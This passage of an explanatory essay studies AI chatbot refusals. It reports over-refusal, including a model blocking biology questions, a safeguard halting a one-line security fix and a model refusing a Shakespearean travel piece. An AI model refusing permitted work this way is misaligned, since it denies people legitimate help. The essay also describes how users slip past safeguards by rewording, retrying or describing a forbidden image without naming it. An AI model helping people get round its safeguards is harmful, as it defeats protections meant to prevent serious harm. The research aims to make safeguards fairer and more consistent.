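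These numbers are invented, and nobody knows q for a biological weapon to within a factor of ten. But the gap between the two limits is so large that a refusal rate absurd for questions about fraud could still be sensible for a narrow set of questions about dangerous viruses.

The same reasoning is weaker for computer security, because some needless refusals are very costly. Suppose one in 1,000 needless refusals blocks a defender during a live attack and costs $100,000. The average cost of a needless refusal rises from $2 to about $102, and the limit for a harm as large as the biological attack falls from 250,000 to about 4,900. Verified access can reduce that cost, but ORF Middle East points out that people drawing up lists of approved organisations can't anticipate whom attackers will target next. If open-weight models can do most of what the closed model refuses, s is high, and the refusal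 prevents less harm.

The formula also leaves out the routes described above. If needless refusals make attackers harder to spot or drive defenders away, the developer has to count that harm on the right-hand side. The harm could be large, since the same error can affect every harmful request the company receives. A developer that hasn't measured it and compares only lost time with prevented attacks may set its filter too strictly.

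Artificial Analysis applies a simpler version of this reasoning when it gives refusals more weight in its Safety Index because of the nature of the harms the index covers. Even for harms with no legitimate use, a developer should remove the needless refusals it can avoid. The large drop in blocked biology questions in Anthropic's tests of its August update suggests that the company could have avoided most of the earlier blocks and still guarded against a biological attack, although it may have had no way of knowing this until it saw how people used the model.

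### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured serious harm, or attempts at it, before and after a developer changed its rate of needless refusals. The Instagram study compared behaviour before and after a restriction, but it counted altered spellings of hashtags.

Kireyev explains that experiments with refusals are difficult because the usual test would require a company to answer risky requests on purpose for some users. Other businesses that build products on the model can't run the test, because they don't control what it refuses. Existing logs are least useful where refusals are most predictable. In one sample, for example, Llama 2 13B refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

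A study of needless refusals would avoid part of this problem, because the company could keep refusing dangerous requests and relax its filter only for harmless ones. It could choose at random which users got the relaxed filter first and count how many people in each group tried to get help with something clearly dangerous. The company would also need to check whether repeated attempts still helped it identify the people seeking dangerous help.

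If one user in 10,000 normally made such an attempt each month and needless refusals raised that rate by a fifth, the company would need about 4.3 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest developers have enough users for this. Completed attacks are far too rare to compare this way, so even a very good experiment could probably measure only attempts.

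## How the wording of a refusal changes the reaction

A chatbot that won't fully answer a request can still reply in several ways. Suppose a homeowner asks how burglars get through back doors.

| Form of refusal | What the chatbot might reply |
|---|---|
| Bare denial | It can't help with that. |
| Denial with a reason | It can't help, because the answer could be useful to a burglar. |
| Redirection | It won't describe break-ins, but it can help with choosing a lock. |
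| Clarifying question | Does the user want to make their own door more secure? |
| Partial compliance | Weak frames and old locks are common problems (with no details of how anyone gets past them). |

A homeowner who still wants an answer after a bare denial has to guess what to change, whereas after the question they only have to say yes. If the form of a refusal affects what people do next, a developer could prevent some attempts to get around its safeguards without changing which requests it refuses. Researchers know a fair amount about which forms people like, but much less about what people do after each one.

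### Which refusals people dislike least

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared several styles of denial in two studies, one on requests the model was technically unable to fulfil and one on requests that a policy restricted. People found brief denials with no reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than the other styles. They generally appreciated replies that diverted them to something else.

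*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added partial compliance to the comparison. In the study, 480 people in the United States each used four simulated chatbots and rated two replies from each, for a total of 3,840 rated replies. Before each request, participants read a motive to adopt. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to turn against a group of people. The replies, all written in advance by GPT-4o, included full answers and every form in the table except the clarifying question.

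Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Among the refusals, they rated partial compliance highest, denials with a reason and redirections in the middle, and bare denials lowest. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as bare denials did.

Partial compliance had an advantage over the other forms because some participants may not have realised that it was a refusal, and users who don't notice a refusal have no reason to try to get around it. Zheng and colleagues made these replies deliberately vague and left out any statement that the chatbot was declining. But the homeowner might mistake a vague answer for a complete one, and users who find out later may feel deceived. Anthropic's plan to degrade some of Fable 5's answers silently caused an outcry for much the same reason. A partial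 answer that states what it leaves out would avoid this problem, but might be less popular than the version in the experiment.

### Good and bad motives

The motive that participants adopted had almost no effect on their ratings when answers and refusals were averaged together. But in a separate analysis, Zheng and colleagues found that people playing a malicious role reacted more negatively to refusals than people playing a benign one.

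Users' motives can affect how they rate a chatbot's refusals without changing their average ratings. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, benign users rate answers 5 and refusals 3, while malicious users rate answers 5.5 and refusals 2.5. If each group gets equal numbers of answers and refusals, both groups' ratings average 4, so motive seems not to matter. But benign users rate refusals two points lower than answers, while malicious users rate them three points lower.

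The second result is less certain than the first. The analysis adjusted for whether the chatbot had responded appropriately, by answering a benign request or refusing a malicious one. In this experiment, the motive and the reply together completely determine whether the response was appropriate. The adjustment therefore overlaps with the difference the analysis was trying to measure, and the data can't cleanly separate the two.

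The participants were also acting, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether they stayed in their roles. Someone pretending to want offensive jokes may not react as a real attacker would. If the result holds up, gentle wording will be least effective at placating the people whom necessary refusals are meant to stop. It could still help with harmless users, who may well receive most of a chatbot's refusals.

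### When the refusals keep coming

Zheng and colleagues showed each participant each form of refusal only once, whereas regular users may see the same wording many times. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether giving a reason still helps when refusals are more frequent. They showed 599 people an AI system's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. One group saw no refusals. The other four groups each saw two or four refusals, either all with a reason or all without one. The table shows participants' average satisfaction with the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5.

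| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal clearly helped when refusals were rare. The smaller gain in the second row could be due to chance, but the difference between the two gains is statistically clear. Even at its best, a refusal with a reason scored less than 2 out of 5.

One possible explanation is that people got tired of the reasons more than of the refusals. The system had only two reasons, so people who saw two refusals read each reason once, while those who saw four read each one twice. Varying the reasons would show whether repetition was the problem. Either way, better wording can probably do little for someone like a biologist at Fable 5's launch, whose work repeatedly set off the filter.

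The refusals in this experiment were explained by a lack of relevant information or by conflicting information, not by safety. Someone who believes that explanation has little reason to push, because the system has no good answer to give. A safety refusal implies that the chatbot may be withholding an answer, which is a much better reason to try again. The experiment therefore gives only indirect evidence about how people react to explained safety refusals.

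It also shows why satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a refusal was right. Half of the answers people saw were false. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones but still preferred them to refusals. They also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did.

### Blame

A reason can also imply that the user has done something wrong. Li and colleagues classified refusals from 16 models using ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Their taxonomy has three layers: whether the model complied, the stated reason for any refusal, and how the refusal was phrased. The stated reason affects who or what seems responsible: the model if the reason is inability, the rules if it is a policy, and the user if it is that the request is unethical.

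In these terms, 70% of the refusals blamed the user, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy, and 1% claimed that the model couldn't help. The models that mostly refused without giving a reason were older ones, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Of all the refusals, 39% included some safer help with the subject.

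Losing the apology may not matter much if the rest of the refusal is a lecture. *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* (Zappavigna, 2025), an analysis of the language of chatbot refusals, found that they tended to moralise even when they opened with an apology.

All the requests in Li and colleagues' test were harmful, so disapproval may have been appropriate in many of the refusals. The same wording does more damage in a needless refusal, because the model is accusing someone who has done nothing wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives for refusing may affect whether users change their behaviour, distrust the model or rephrase the request. They studied only the models' replies, so this remains a hypothesis.

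The people Tang and colleagues interviewed about mental health support describe how such an accusation feels. The man who was refused after a remark about alcohol felt that the chatbot was no longer on his side, and he began to worry about what would happen to the information he had given it. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT told her it couldn't break curses for her. She hadn't wanted it to, and she found its attempts to steer her towards fiction insulting.

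One interviewee, however, came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle ones. Blunt refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she could at least tell when a safeguard had been triggered. She called the softer kind "camouflage". She thought they might suit newcomers, but that regular users learn to recognise the stock phrases and then find the whole conversation harder to trust. Zheng and colleagues' participants had no time to get used to partial compliance, so it might also lose some of its popularity as users become familiar with it.

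She also praised Replika, a companion chatbot, for saying it was still learning how to talk about a subject. This wording avoids blaming the user, but the claim may not be true, and it could encourage people to try again later.

People's first reactions to a refusal may not last. Tang and colleagues asked 53 users and mental health professionals to rate the psychological effects of refusals in written scenarios, on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful. The average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term ones. Zheng and colleagues collected ratings immediately after each reply, when a justified refusal may look worse than it does a week later.

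### Asking before refusing

The man who had mentioned alcohol suggested that the chatbot could say how it had understood him and ask whether that was right. The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed described doing something similar with clients. One said that if a user asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine, she would want to know what the person hoped to get from it. Another said that when a client mentions suicide, she asks whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out, and becomes more concerned with each yes.

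People with harmful aims can lie when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, but how much this matters depends on the request. If someone asks how to kill a program, the chatbot can ask whether they mean closing software. A person who falsely says yes will get instructions for closing software, which are no use for anything worse. The homeowner's case is harder because an explanation of how burglars get in is equally useful to a burglar, who can claim to be a homeowner if the chatbot asks why they want to know.

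A chatbot can safely ask *what* someone wants whenever the harmless meaning of the request has a harmless answer. Asking *why* they want it protects much less, unless the chatbot can check the reply. Giving an honest reason may not even help the user, since Campbell and colleagues found that claims of permission seemed to make refusals more likely.

Zheng and colleagues leave chatbots that ask for clarification to future work, and Nahar and colleagues didn't test them either. The support for clarifying questions therefore comes from a handful of interviews and from what therapists do. Still, an honest user loses only a few seconds by answering a question, which is usually better than a needless refusal.

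### From satisfaction to behaviour

None of these studies measured whether the wording of a refusal changed the user's next prompt. Both Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues showed people prewritten replies and asked for ratings. Their closest measure of behaviour was a question about whether people would use the system again. Kireyev's chat logs contain the user's next message, but that study compared refusals with answers and did not compare different wordings of a refusal.

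Ratings are a weak substitute for data on what users do next. Someone who likes a partial answer may stop there or see it as an opening to ask for the rest, and someone annoyed by a bare denial may try a jailbreak or close the window. The popularity of partial compliance is a good reason to use it where it is safe, but it isn't evidence that people will try less often to get around a safeguard.

The best behavioural evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts that break a forum's rules and sometimes explain why. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, which is encouraging for chatbots. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, a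 survey by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), users who got an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to be willing to post again.

However, moderators choose when to explain, and they may explain more often to people who seem to have made an honest mistake. Those people might have broken fewer rules later even without an explanation.

A fall in removals is also ambiguous. The share of a user's posts that moderators remove is roughly

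share removed = share that break the rules × share of those that moderators catch

Suppose 12.5% of someone's posts break the rules and moderators catch 80% of them, so they remove 10% of the posts. If the figure later falls to 8%, the user may be breaking the rules less often (10% of posts, with 80% caught) or breaking them just as often and hiding it better (12.5% of posts, with 64% caught). The removal rate alone can't show whether the user has learned the rule or learned to evade it. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Who, Why, and How* that earlier research on explanations hasn't settled which of these happens.

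Shan and Qiu followed about 10,000 Reddit users and found that after a post was removed, people broke fewer rules and their posts got more upvotes, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). Both effects were stronger when the user had received an explanation or guidelines. Upvotes come from other users, so they are some evidence that people had really adapted to the community, but not proof, because a disguised violation can be popular too.

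Zhou and colleagues studied the wording of 11.8 million removal messages from 2021 to 2025. They measured resistance by how often moderators acted against a user again, relative to how much the user posted. Messages that gave causal reasons or had a warm tone were associated with less resistance. Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, and this link was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems such as being too new to post. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a long justification makes the intervention feel more serious and provokes people.

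It is just as plausible that moderators write more to the users who have behaved worst. Most users never had a second removal, so the differences also depend on a small minority. Zhou and colleagues count only violations that moderators noticed, so a user who became better at evading detection would look compliant.

More than half of the bot messages in this data concerned account problems, which people can often solve by waiting or verifying their account. They know what to do and have no reason to hide anything. A chatbot refusal is comparable if a small change would make the request acceptable, as with the word "kill", but less so if the chatbot will never give the user what they want. A Reddit user also has to follow the rules in future posts, while a chatbot user may need only one answer.

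### The dilemma of explanation

When a chatbot explains a refusal, honest users learn what to clarify, but hostile users also learn what triggered the safeguard. If one of eight features in a request caused the refusal and a user changes one feature per attempt, they will need 4.5 attempts on average to find the right one without an explanation. If the chatbot names the feature, they need only one. This spares a student and a fraudster the same number of attempts, and the fraudster also avoids failures that might have drawn the developer's attention.

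*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks on 181 models and found that just knowing whether a model has a defence can sometimes help an attacker.

Explaining a refusal helps attackers more when the safeguard responds to something superficial, such as a particular word, than when it responds to the harm itself. An attacker who learns which word triggered the refusal can drop it and keep everything else. But if a chatbot refuses to help someone make a nerve agent, it can openly say why, because the attacker can't change the subject without giving up the goal. Superficial triggers also often cause needless refusals, so explanations are often riskiest in the cases where honest users would benefit most from them.

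The reason a chatbot gives for refusing may also be wrong. A model can give an ethical justification when harmless wording triggered the refusal, as in the training experiments by Xue and colleagues. An honest user who responds to the stated reason will change the wrong part of the request, and if a later attempt happens to work, they will learn a false rule about what triggers refusals.

Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, measured how explaining refusals affects attacks on AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Attackers achieved their goal in 30.3% of cases when a safeguard blocked actions without explanation, and in 39.3% when it gave explanations that followed handwritten rules. Refining both the safeguard's decisions and its explanations over repeated rounds against a simulated attacker brought the figure back down to 31.1% and let agents complete more of their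 legitimate tasks. Explanations therefore don't have to help attackers much, but developers can't assume that sensible-looking ones are safe without testing them against someone trying to exploit them.

The solution depends partly on the user and the attacker being different people, a separation that chatbots usually lack. Man and colleagues define a safe explanation for cases in which an honest user has given the agent a task and an outsider is trying to hijack it. The safeguard has a verified copy of the user's request, so it can point the agent back to that request without revealing how the outsider might succeed. In an ordinary chat, the user may be the attacker, so any hint that helps an honest user recover from a refusal can also help an attacker.

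## Ways to make safeguards more consistent

Better wording may make a refusal easier to accept, but it doesn't change the decision to refuse. To keep refusals from varying between attempts, developers have to change how that decision is made.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Safety training has traditionally taught models to judge requests, and people can make the same request sound innocent or sinister. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. When asked in two ways for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, o3 answered one version in full and flatly refused the other.

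Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, teaches a model to judge its own answer. A safe-completion is the most helpful reply that stays within the developer's safety rules. It can be a full answer, partial compliance, or a refusal that suggests something safer. During training, automated graders score each reply for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is

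r = h × s

In a hypothetical example, an answer with dangerous details scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

OpenAI's old rules on crime required the model to refuse any request that sought, or closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing. Under the new rules, the model considers whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so it can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods.

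If a model gives every version of a request at most the answer that is safe to give anyone, rewording gains a user very little. The model should still refuse to give even general information to someone who states a harmful aim. That person could try again without stating the aim, but would get only the general information that everyone else can get.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The cleanest comparison was between two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe replies to malicious prompts also scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse.

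The failures also seem to have become less dangerous. Among unsafe replies to 620 biology prompts, a grader rated 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completions may explain only part of the improvement. In the more controlled comparison, the new method did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime. Yuan and colleagues drew four replies to each prompt but report averages, which don't show how often the four agreed.

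*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency more directly, using 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious prompt about the same task, and each ambiguous prompt has four rewordings. Averaged over 20 models, all five wordings got safe answers for 53% of the ambiguous prompts, all five got unsafe answers for 21%, and the answers were mixed for 25%.

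Differences in wording can't explain all the mixed sets. Uppaal and colleagues ran the commercial models with their usual randomness, which can produce mixed sets by chance. A model that answered safely 95% of the time regardless of wording would do so in 23% of sets. The grader was also unreliable on ambiguous prompts. Its harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the humans differed from one another by 0.56.

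When models partially complied with an ambiguous request by giving a general answer, the grader judged the answer unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than when they answered directly (52%). The rate was 19% when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. Models may save general answers for the riskiest requests, which would make those answers look worse than they are. But leaving out the steps isn't enough to make an answer safe, because a general answer can still reveal a weak point or explain why a method works.

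Uppaal and colleagues also showed models the prompts they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of reply would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often classified these prompts as calling for a limited answer or a refusal. If a model can identify the risk when asked separately, a second check on the finished answer could catch some unsafe answers before the user sees them.

Models that handle images were further behind in 2025. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe-completions, at an average of only 7.9%. The smallest GPT-5 model reached 12.9%, but it was also the least stable when the input changed slightly.

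Outright refusals were very rare in the OpenSafeIntent tests. Users of models that rarely refuse would less often see the same request refused once and answered the next time, so fewer of them might learn to retry. But the amount of detail still varies between attempts, so someone who asks several times and compares the answers could collect more information than any single answer was meant to include.

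### Training away misleading cues

If needless refusals come from harmless wording that resembles harmful training examples, a developer can add harmless examples with the same wording to the training data. Xue and colleagues retrained Llama 3 with 248 such examples, and it refused 21% of a set of ordinary requests, compared with 57% when they used about 22,000 generic harmless examples.

With this improvement, the model also refused fewer harmful requests. On one test, the share it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, and on two others it rose from zero to 2–3%. When Xue and colleagues chose harmless examples that were less like the harmful ones, the 8.0% figure fell to 3.5%, but the model again refused more than half of the ordinary requests. Their program counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, so some of the replies counted as failures may have contained nothing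 harmful.

Training models on closely matched pairs of harmless and harmful requests may work better. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes models trained this way. In one of its test pairs, both prompts name the same event or institution, but one asks for an explanation and the other asks the model to persuade people. Needless refusals of borderline requests fell sharply, while refusals of harmful requests stayed high.

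Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied the other half of the training data, the replies. A typical refusal opens with a stock apology and then explains why the request is dangerous. They trained small models on different versions of the same 256 safety examples, mixed with ordinary ones. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B responded after this training to two tests of harmless questions that look harmful and two tests of harmful questions.

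| Replies in the safety examples | Harmless questions answered | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the specific danger | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

Kim and Kim think a fixed opening encourages the model to link refusal with individual words. To check, they added the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. The rate also fell for "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal", though each test had only 50 questions. Even a friendly fixed opening that thanked the user for asking made needless refusals more common, so the repetition seems to cause much of the problem.

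Removing the stock phrase takes little effort, and it didn't make the models more vulnerable to standard jailbreaks. But on one test the Llama model answered three times as many harmful questions as before. A similar increase on questions about weapons would be serious. Users may also be unsure whether a model has refused if it explains a danger without saying that it won't help.

Neither study measured flip rates. A model that relies less on superficial words should respond more consistently to different wordings of the same request, but borderline requests could still get different answers by chance.

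### Remembering earlier requests

A safeguard that evaluates each message separately gives a persistent user a new chance with every attempt. It could instead compare each new request with recent refusals and refuse again if the user still wants the same thing.

Suppose a chatbot answers a certain harmful request 5% of the time. Someone who sends it ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer if the chatbot decides anew each time, but only 5% if it keeps its first decision. Now suppose the chatbot also refuses 10% of harmless requests by chance. After one resend, 1% of honest users are still without an answer if the chatbot decides anew, compared with 10% if it keeps its first decision.

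Memory therefore preserves mistaken decisions as well as correct ones. Under a fairer rule, the system would keep refusing when a user resends the request or offers a new pretext, but would reconsider after a real clarification.

Checking whole conversations also helps catch cases where a model answers safely at first and unsafely later. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested three-message conversations in which the user said they intended to treat themselves. The model's first answer was safe in 2,915 conversations, but in 1,789 of these (61%) its second or third answer was unsafe. In 405 cases only the second answer was unsafe, so a check on just the first and last answers would have missed it.

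A check within one conversation wouldn't catch most retries, though, since Deshmukh and colleagues found that people usually retry an edited prompt in a new conversation. To catch those, the developer would have to link requests across an account, and a list of someone's refused requests could reveal their illness, sexual interests or legal trouble. The man who told Tang and colleagues about his drinking was already worried about what would happen to that information.

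A developer could limit the intrusion by keeping the list for only a few hours, restricting it to the most dangerous subjects, and storing a numerical fingerprint of each request instead of the text. But a fingerprint that can recognise a reworded request will still reveal something about its subject. The list also wouldn't work against people who open a new account or use another service, and it could mistake one person for another when they share an account.

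A developer that records refusals to keep its decisions consistent should protect honest users from having those records used against them. It can remember a refusal without treating every rewording as a sign of bad intent. Closing an account should require stronger evidence, such as repeated attempts to get the same clearly dangerous material under different pretexts, and the user should be able to appeal.

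### Checking who is asking

Verified access helps when the text of a request isn't enough to tell legitimate users from malicious ones. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems, may send exactly the same message as a criminal. If the developer has already checked who the tester is, the model doesn't have to rely on a claim that anyone could type.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for paying customers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers the testing of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. All tiers ban activities including extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent.

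In October 2026, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. By December its targets were two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but high demand was making Red Team Access reviews take longer. Individuals must provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says a company called Persona holds these images and Anthropic staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

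OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for people who provide more proof that they are defenders. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation, security skills and planned work, and says approval isn't automatic. Organisations must also accept OpenAI's separate terms as part of their contract.

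The terms put some people off. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over an ID and giving up control of company data with no guarantee of acceptance. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

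This is one angry blog post, but it shows where the boundary causes trouble. Anthropic says users don't need the programme for everyday work such as patching known issues, but may need it to validate an exploit, which means proving that an attacker could use a flaw. A careful engineer often wants that proof before and after a fix, so the model can help with one step of a job and refuse the next.

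Approval doesn't end the inconsistency either. Anthropic warns that members may still run into refusals and filter blocks on work their tier allows, and the security researchers who complained in July said this happens to verified users. Outsiders can't tell how much the programme helps unless Anthropic publishes refusal rates for the same people and tasks before and after approval.

The scheme also creates new weak points. A criminal who steals a verified account gets its looser safeguards. Anthropic tries to prevent this with strict login rules, and from December 15, 2026 it won't allow long-lived access keys even in the lowest tier. Small teams may struggle to meet such rules. A company that first applies during an attack won't get access right away, so defenders need to apply in advance.

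### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Repeated requests can't extract information a model doesn't have. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to use this in training Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

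In other words, the model's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That could stop some attacks, but the model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Much of hacking is understanding code and working patiently through a problem, and a developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model for programmers. The method should work better for harms that depend on specific facts, such as the details of a rare dangerous process, although a capable model may work out some of those facts itself.

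Removing knowledge from a model is especially suitable for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the filters. This safeguard doesn't depend on the wording of a request, so users can't get around it by rephrasing or retrying. Someone with enough skill and data could still train the missing material back in or give the model documents that contain it. Defenders also lose access to the knowledge, and developers can't restore it for a verified user the way they could by turning off a filter.

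Users may find missing knowledge harder to recognise than a refusal, because a model that lacks a fact can give a confident wrong answer. A user who mistakes that answer for a hidden refusal may waste time rewording the question.

Developers can also make a model more cautious during early training, but it may then refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes SafeLM, a model made safer at this stage. It refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and it wouldn't help with an advertisement for nappies because they are children's products. The paper's own method, which adds regular reflections on safety to the training text, cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 9.9% to between 1% and 3%.

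### Writing narrower rules

Some needless refusals come from rules that cover far more than the harm they are meant to prevent. *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets an image generator's administrator ban something only in a particular context. For example, a rule could block pictures of the actor Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's but allow other pictures of him.

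Moderator changes an image model to keep it from producing forbidden content. It first trains a copy of the model to produce that content and records how the copy's weights change. It then shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction. Users get a picture without the forbidden content instead of a refusal.

To test it, Wang and colleagues asked 32 people to produce forbidden images with an ordinary model and with a moderated one. The forbidden images were harmless stand-ins, such as a cat in place of a frightening snake, and participants weren't told the rules. They had 15 attempts per task and earned an extra dollar for getting past the moderation. Everyone succeeded quickly with the ordinary model, but 65% failed with the moderated one, and the rest needed 8.3 times as many attempts. Those who succeeded often described the forbidden thing without naming it, or asked for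 something closely related.

These results suggest that the safeguards are more useful for delaying people than for stopping them. If every attempt had the same chance of success, and 65% of participants failed all 15 attempts, that chance would be about 2.8%, and half of the participants would succeed within about 25 attempts. People with a stronger motive than a dollar might well continue that long. They might also learn from each attempt, and copying a method would save them most of the work.

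Narrow rules can also affect unrelated outputs. One tester wrote a rule that replaced Einstein with a bear and later found that the model sometimes turned other people into bears. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of rules from 6 to 20, unrelated images got worse. A chatbot developer who writes hundreds of exceptions may face a similar problem if the rules overlap or conflict. Still, Anthropic's rewritten biology filter suggests that exempting harmless uses can work well for text, at least when experts help define the exemptions.

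The user study measured only how hard it was to break the rules. It didn't compare narrow rules with broad ones or check whether people who could make most of the images they wanted were less interested in getting past moderation.

### Consistent mistakes

A chatbot that refused every question about protein would be perfectly consistent, with a flip rate of zero, but its users would still have good reason to look for a way around it. At launch, Fable 5 came close to doing this with biology questions.

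Making decisions more stable can make some of them worse. Suppose a developer runs a safeguard five times on each request and follows the majority. If a single run wrongly refuses a harmless request 20% of the time, the majority will do so only 6% of the time. But if a single run wrongly refuses it 60% of the time, the majority will do so 68% of the time. Voting also makes the safeguard more likely to answer a harmful request that a single run would answer more than half the time. The developer therefore has to correct the errors the safeguard usually makes before adding voting.

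Randomly varying a filter's threshold on every attempt would make its boundary harder to map than a stable one, but users could again get harmful requests through by resending them. If a borderline harmful request has a 30% chance of getting through each time, someone who sends it five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once.

A better version would draw the threshold once for each account and keep it for, say, a month. Resending the same text would gain nothing, and a workaround that works for one person might still fail for another. Suppose a posted workaround gets past the threshold on 30% of accounts, and everyone who succeeds leads two more people to try it. Each person who tries it then leads an average of 0.6 others to try it, so the workaround dies out. If the threshold instead changed on every attempt and people tried five times, the average would be about 1.7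 and the workaround would spread.

This is only arithmetic, and the scheme has drawbacks. Two colleagues could send the same harmless question and get different answers, which would look arbitrary to both. People assigned a strict threshold would get more needless refusals all month. An attacker with five accounts would be back to an 83% chance. Deliberate randomness therefore makes most sense where accounts are hard to replace, and only inside the safety margin, where an answer is unlikely to do harm. Even the most lenient threshold should block requests for serious harm.

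### A test for developers

A developer can measure most of this before releasing a model or changing a filter. OpenSafeIntent and Jordan's study already include many of the parts needed for these measurements.

1. Write matched pairs of requests that share a subject and a level of detail, one harmless and one seriously harmful. Reword each of them several times without changing what it asks for.
2. Send every wording 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation, through the product that customers use and with its filters on.
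3. Record whether each reply is a full answer, partial compliance or a refusal, and whether the model or a filter stopped it. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if judges from two different model families agreed, and logged filter blocks separately.
4. After each refusal, resend the request, reword it, and clarify its purpose. Try each of these in the same conversation and in a new one.
5. Calculate the flip rate across repeated runs, the flip rate across wordings, and the share of refusals that each kind of retry overturns.

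For a plain resend in a new conversation, the developer can estimate that last share from the repeated runs. If p_i is the chance that request i gets an answer, and each attempt is independent, the share of refusals that one resend overturns is

R = Σ (1 − p_i) × p_i / Σ (1 − p_i)

Suppose a chatbot always answers 90 of 100 harmless requests, never answers 5, and answers the other 5 half of the time. On the first attempt, it will refuse 7.5 requests on average, and resending each refused request once will get about 17% of them answered.

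Results for harmless and seriously harmful requests need separate columns, because the same number can be good for one and terrible for the other.

| Measure | Harmless requests | Seriously harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at the first attempt | As few as possible | As near to all as possible |
| Flip rate | Low, with nearly all runs answered | Low, with nearly all runs refused |
| Refusals overturned by a plain resend | Few, since a high share means that chance caused many refusals | None |
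| Refusals overturned by an honest clarification | Most | Does not apply |
| Refusals overturned by a new pretext | Does not apply | None |

Like Al Hasan and Biswas's study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no link between the two errors, with a rank correlation of −0.10 across 72 models. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions, while the average was 11.9%.

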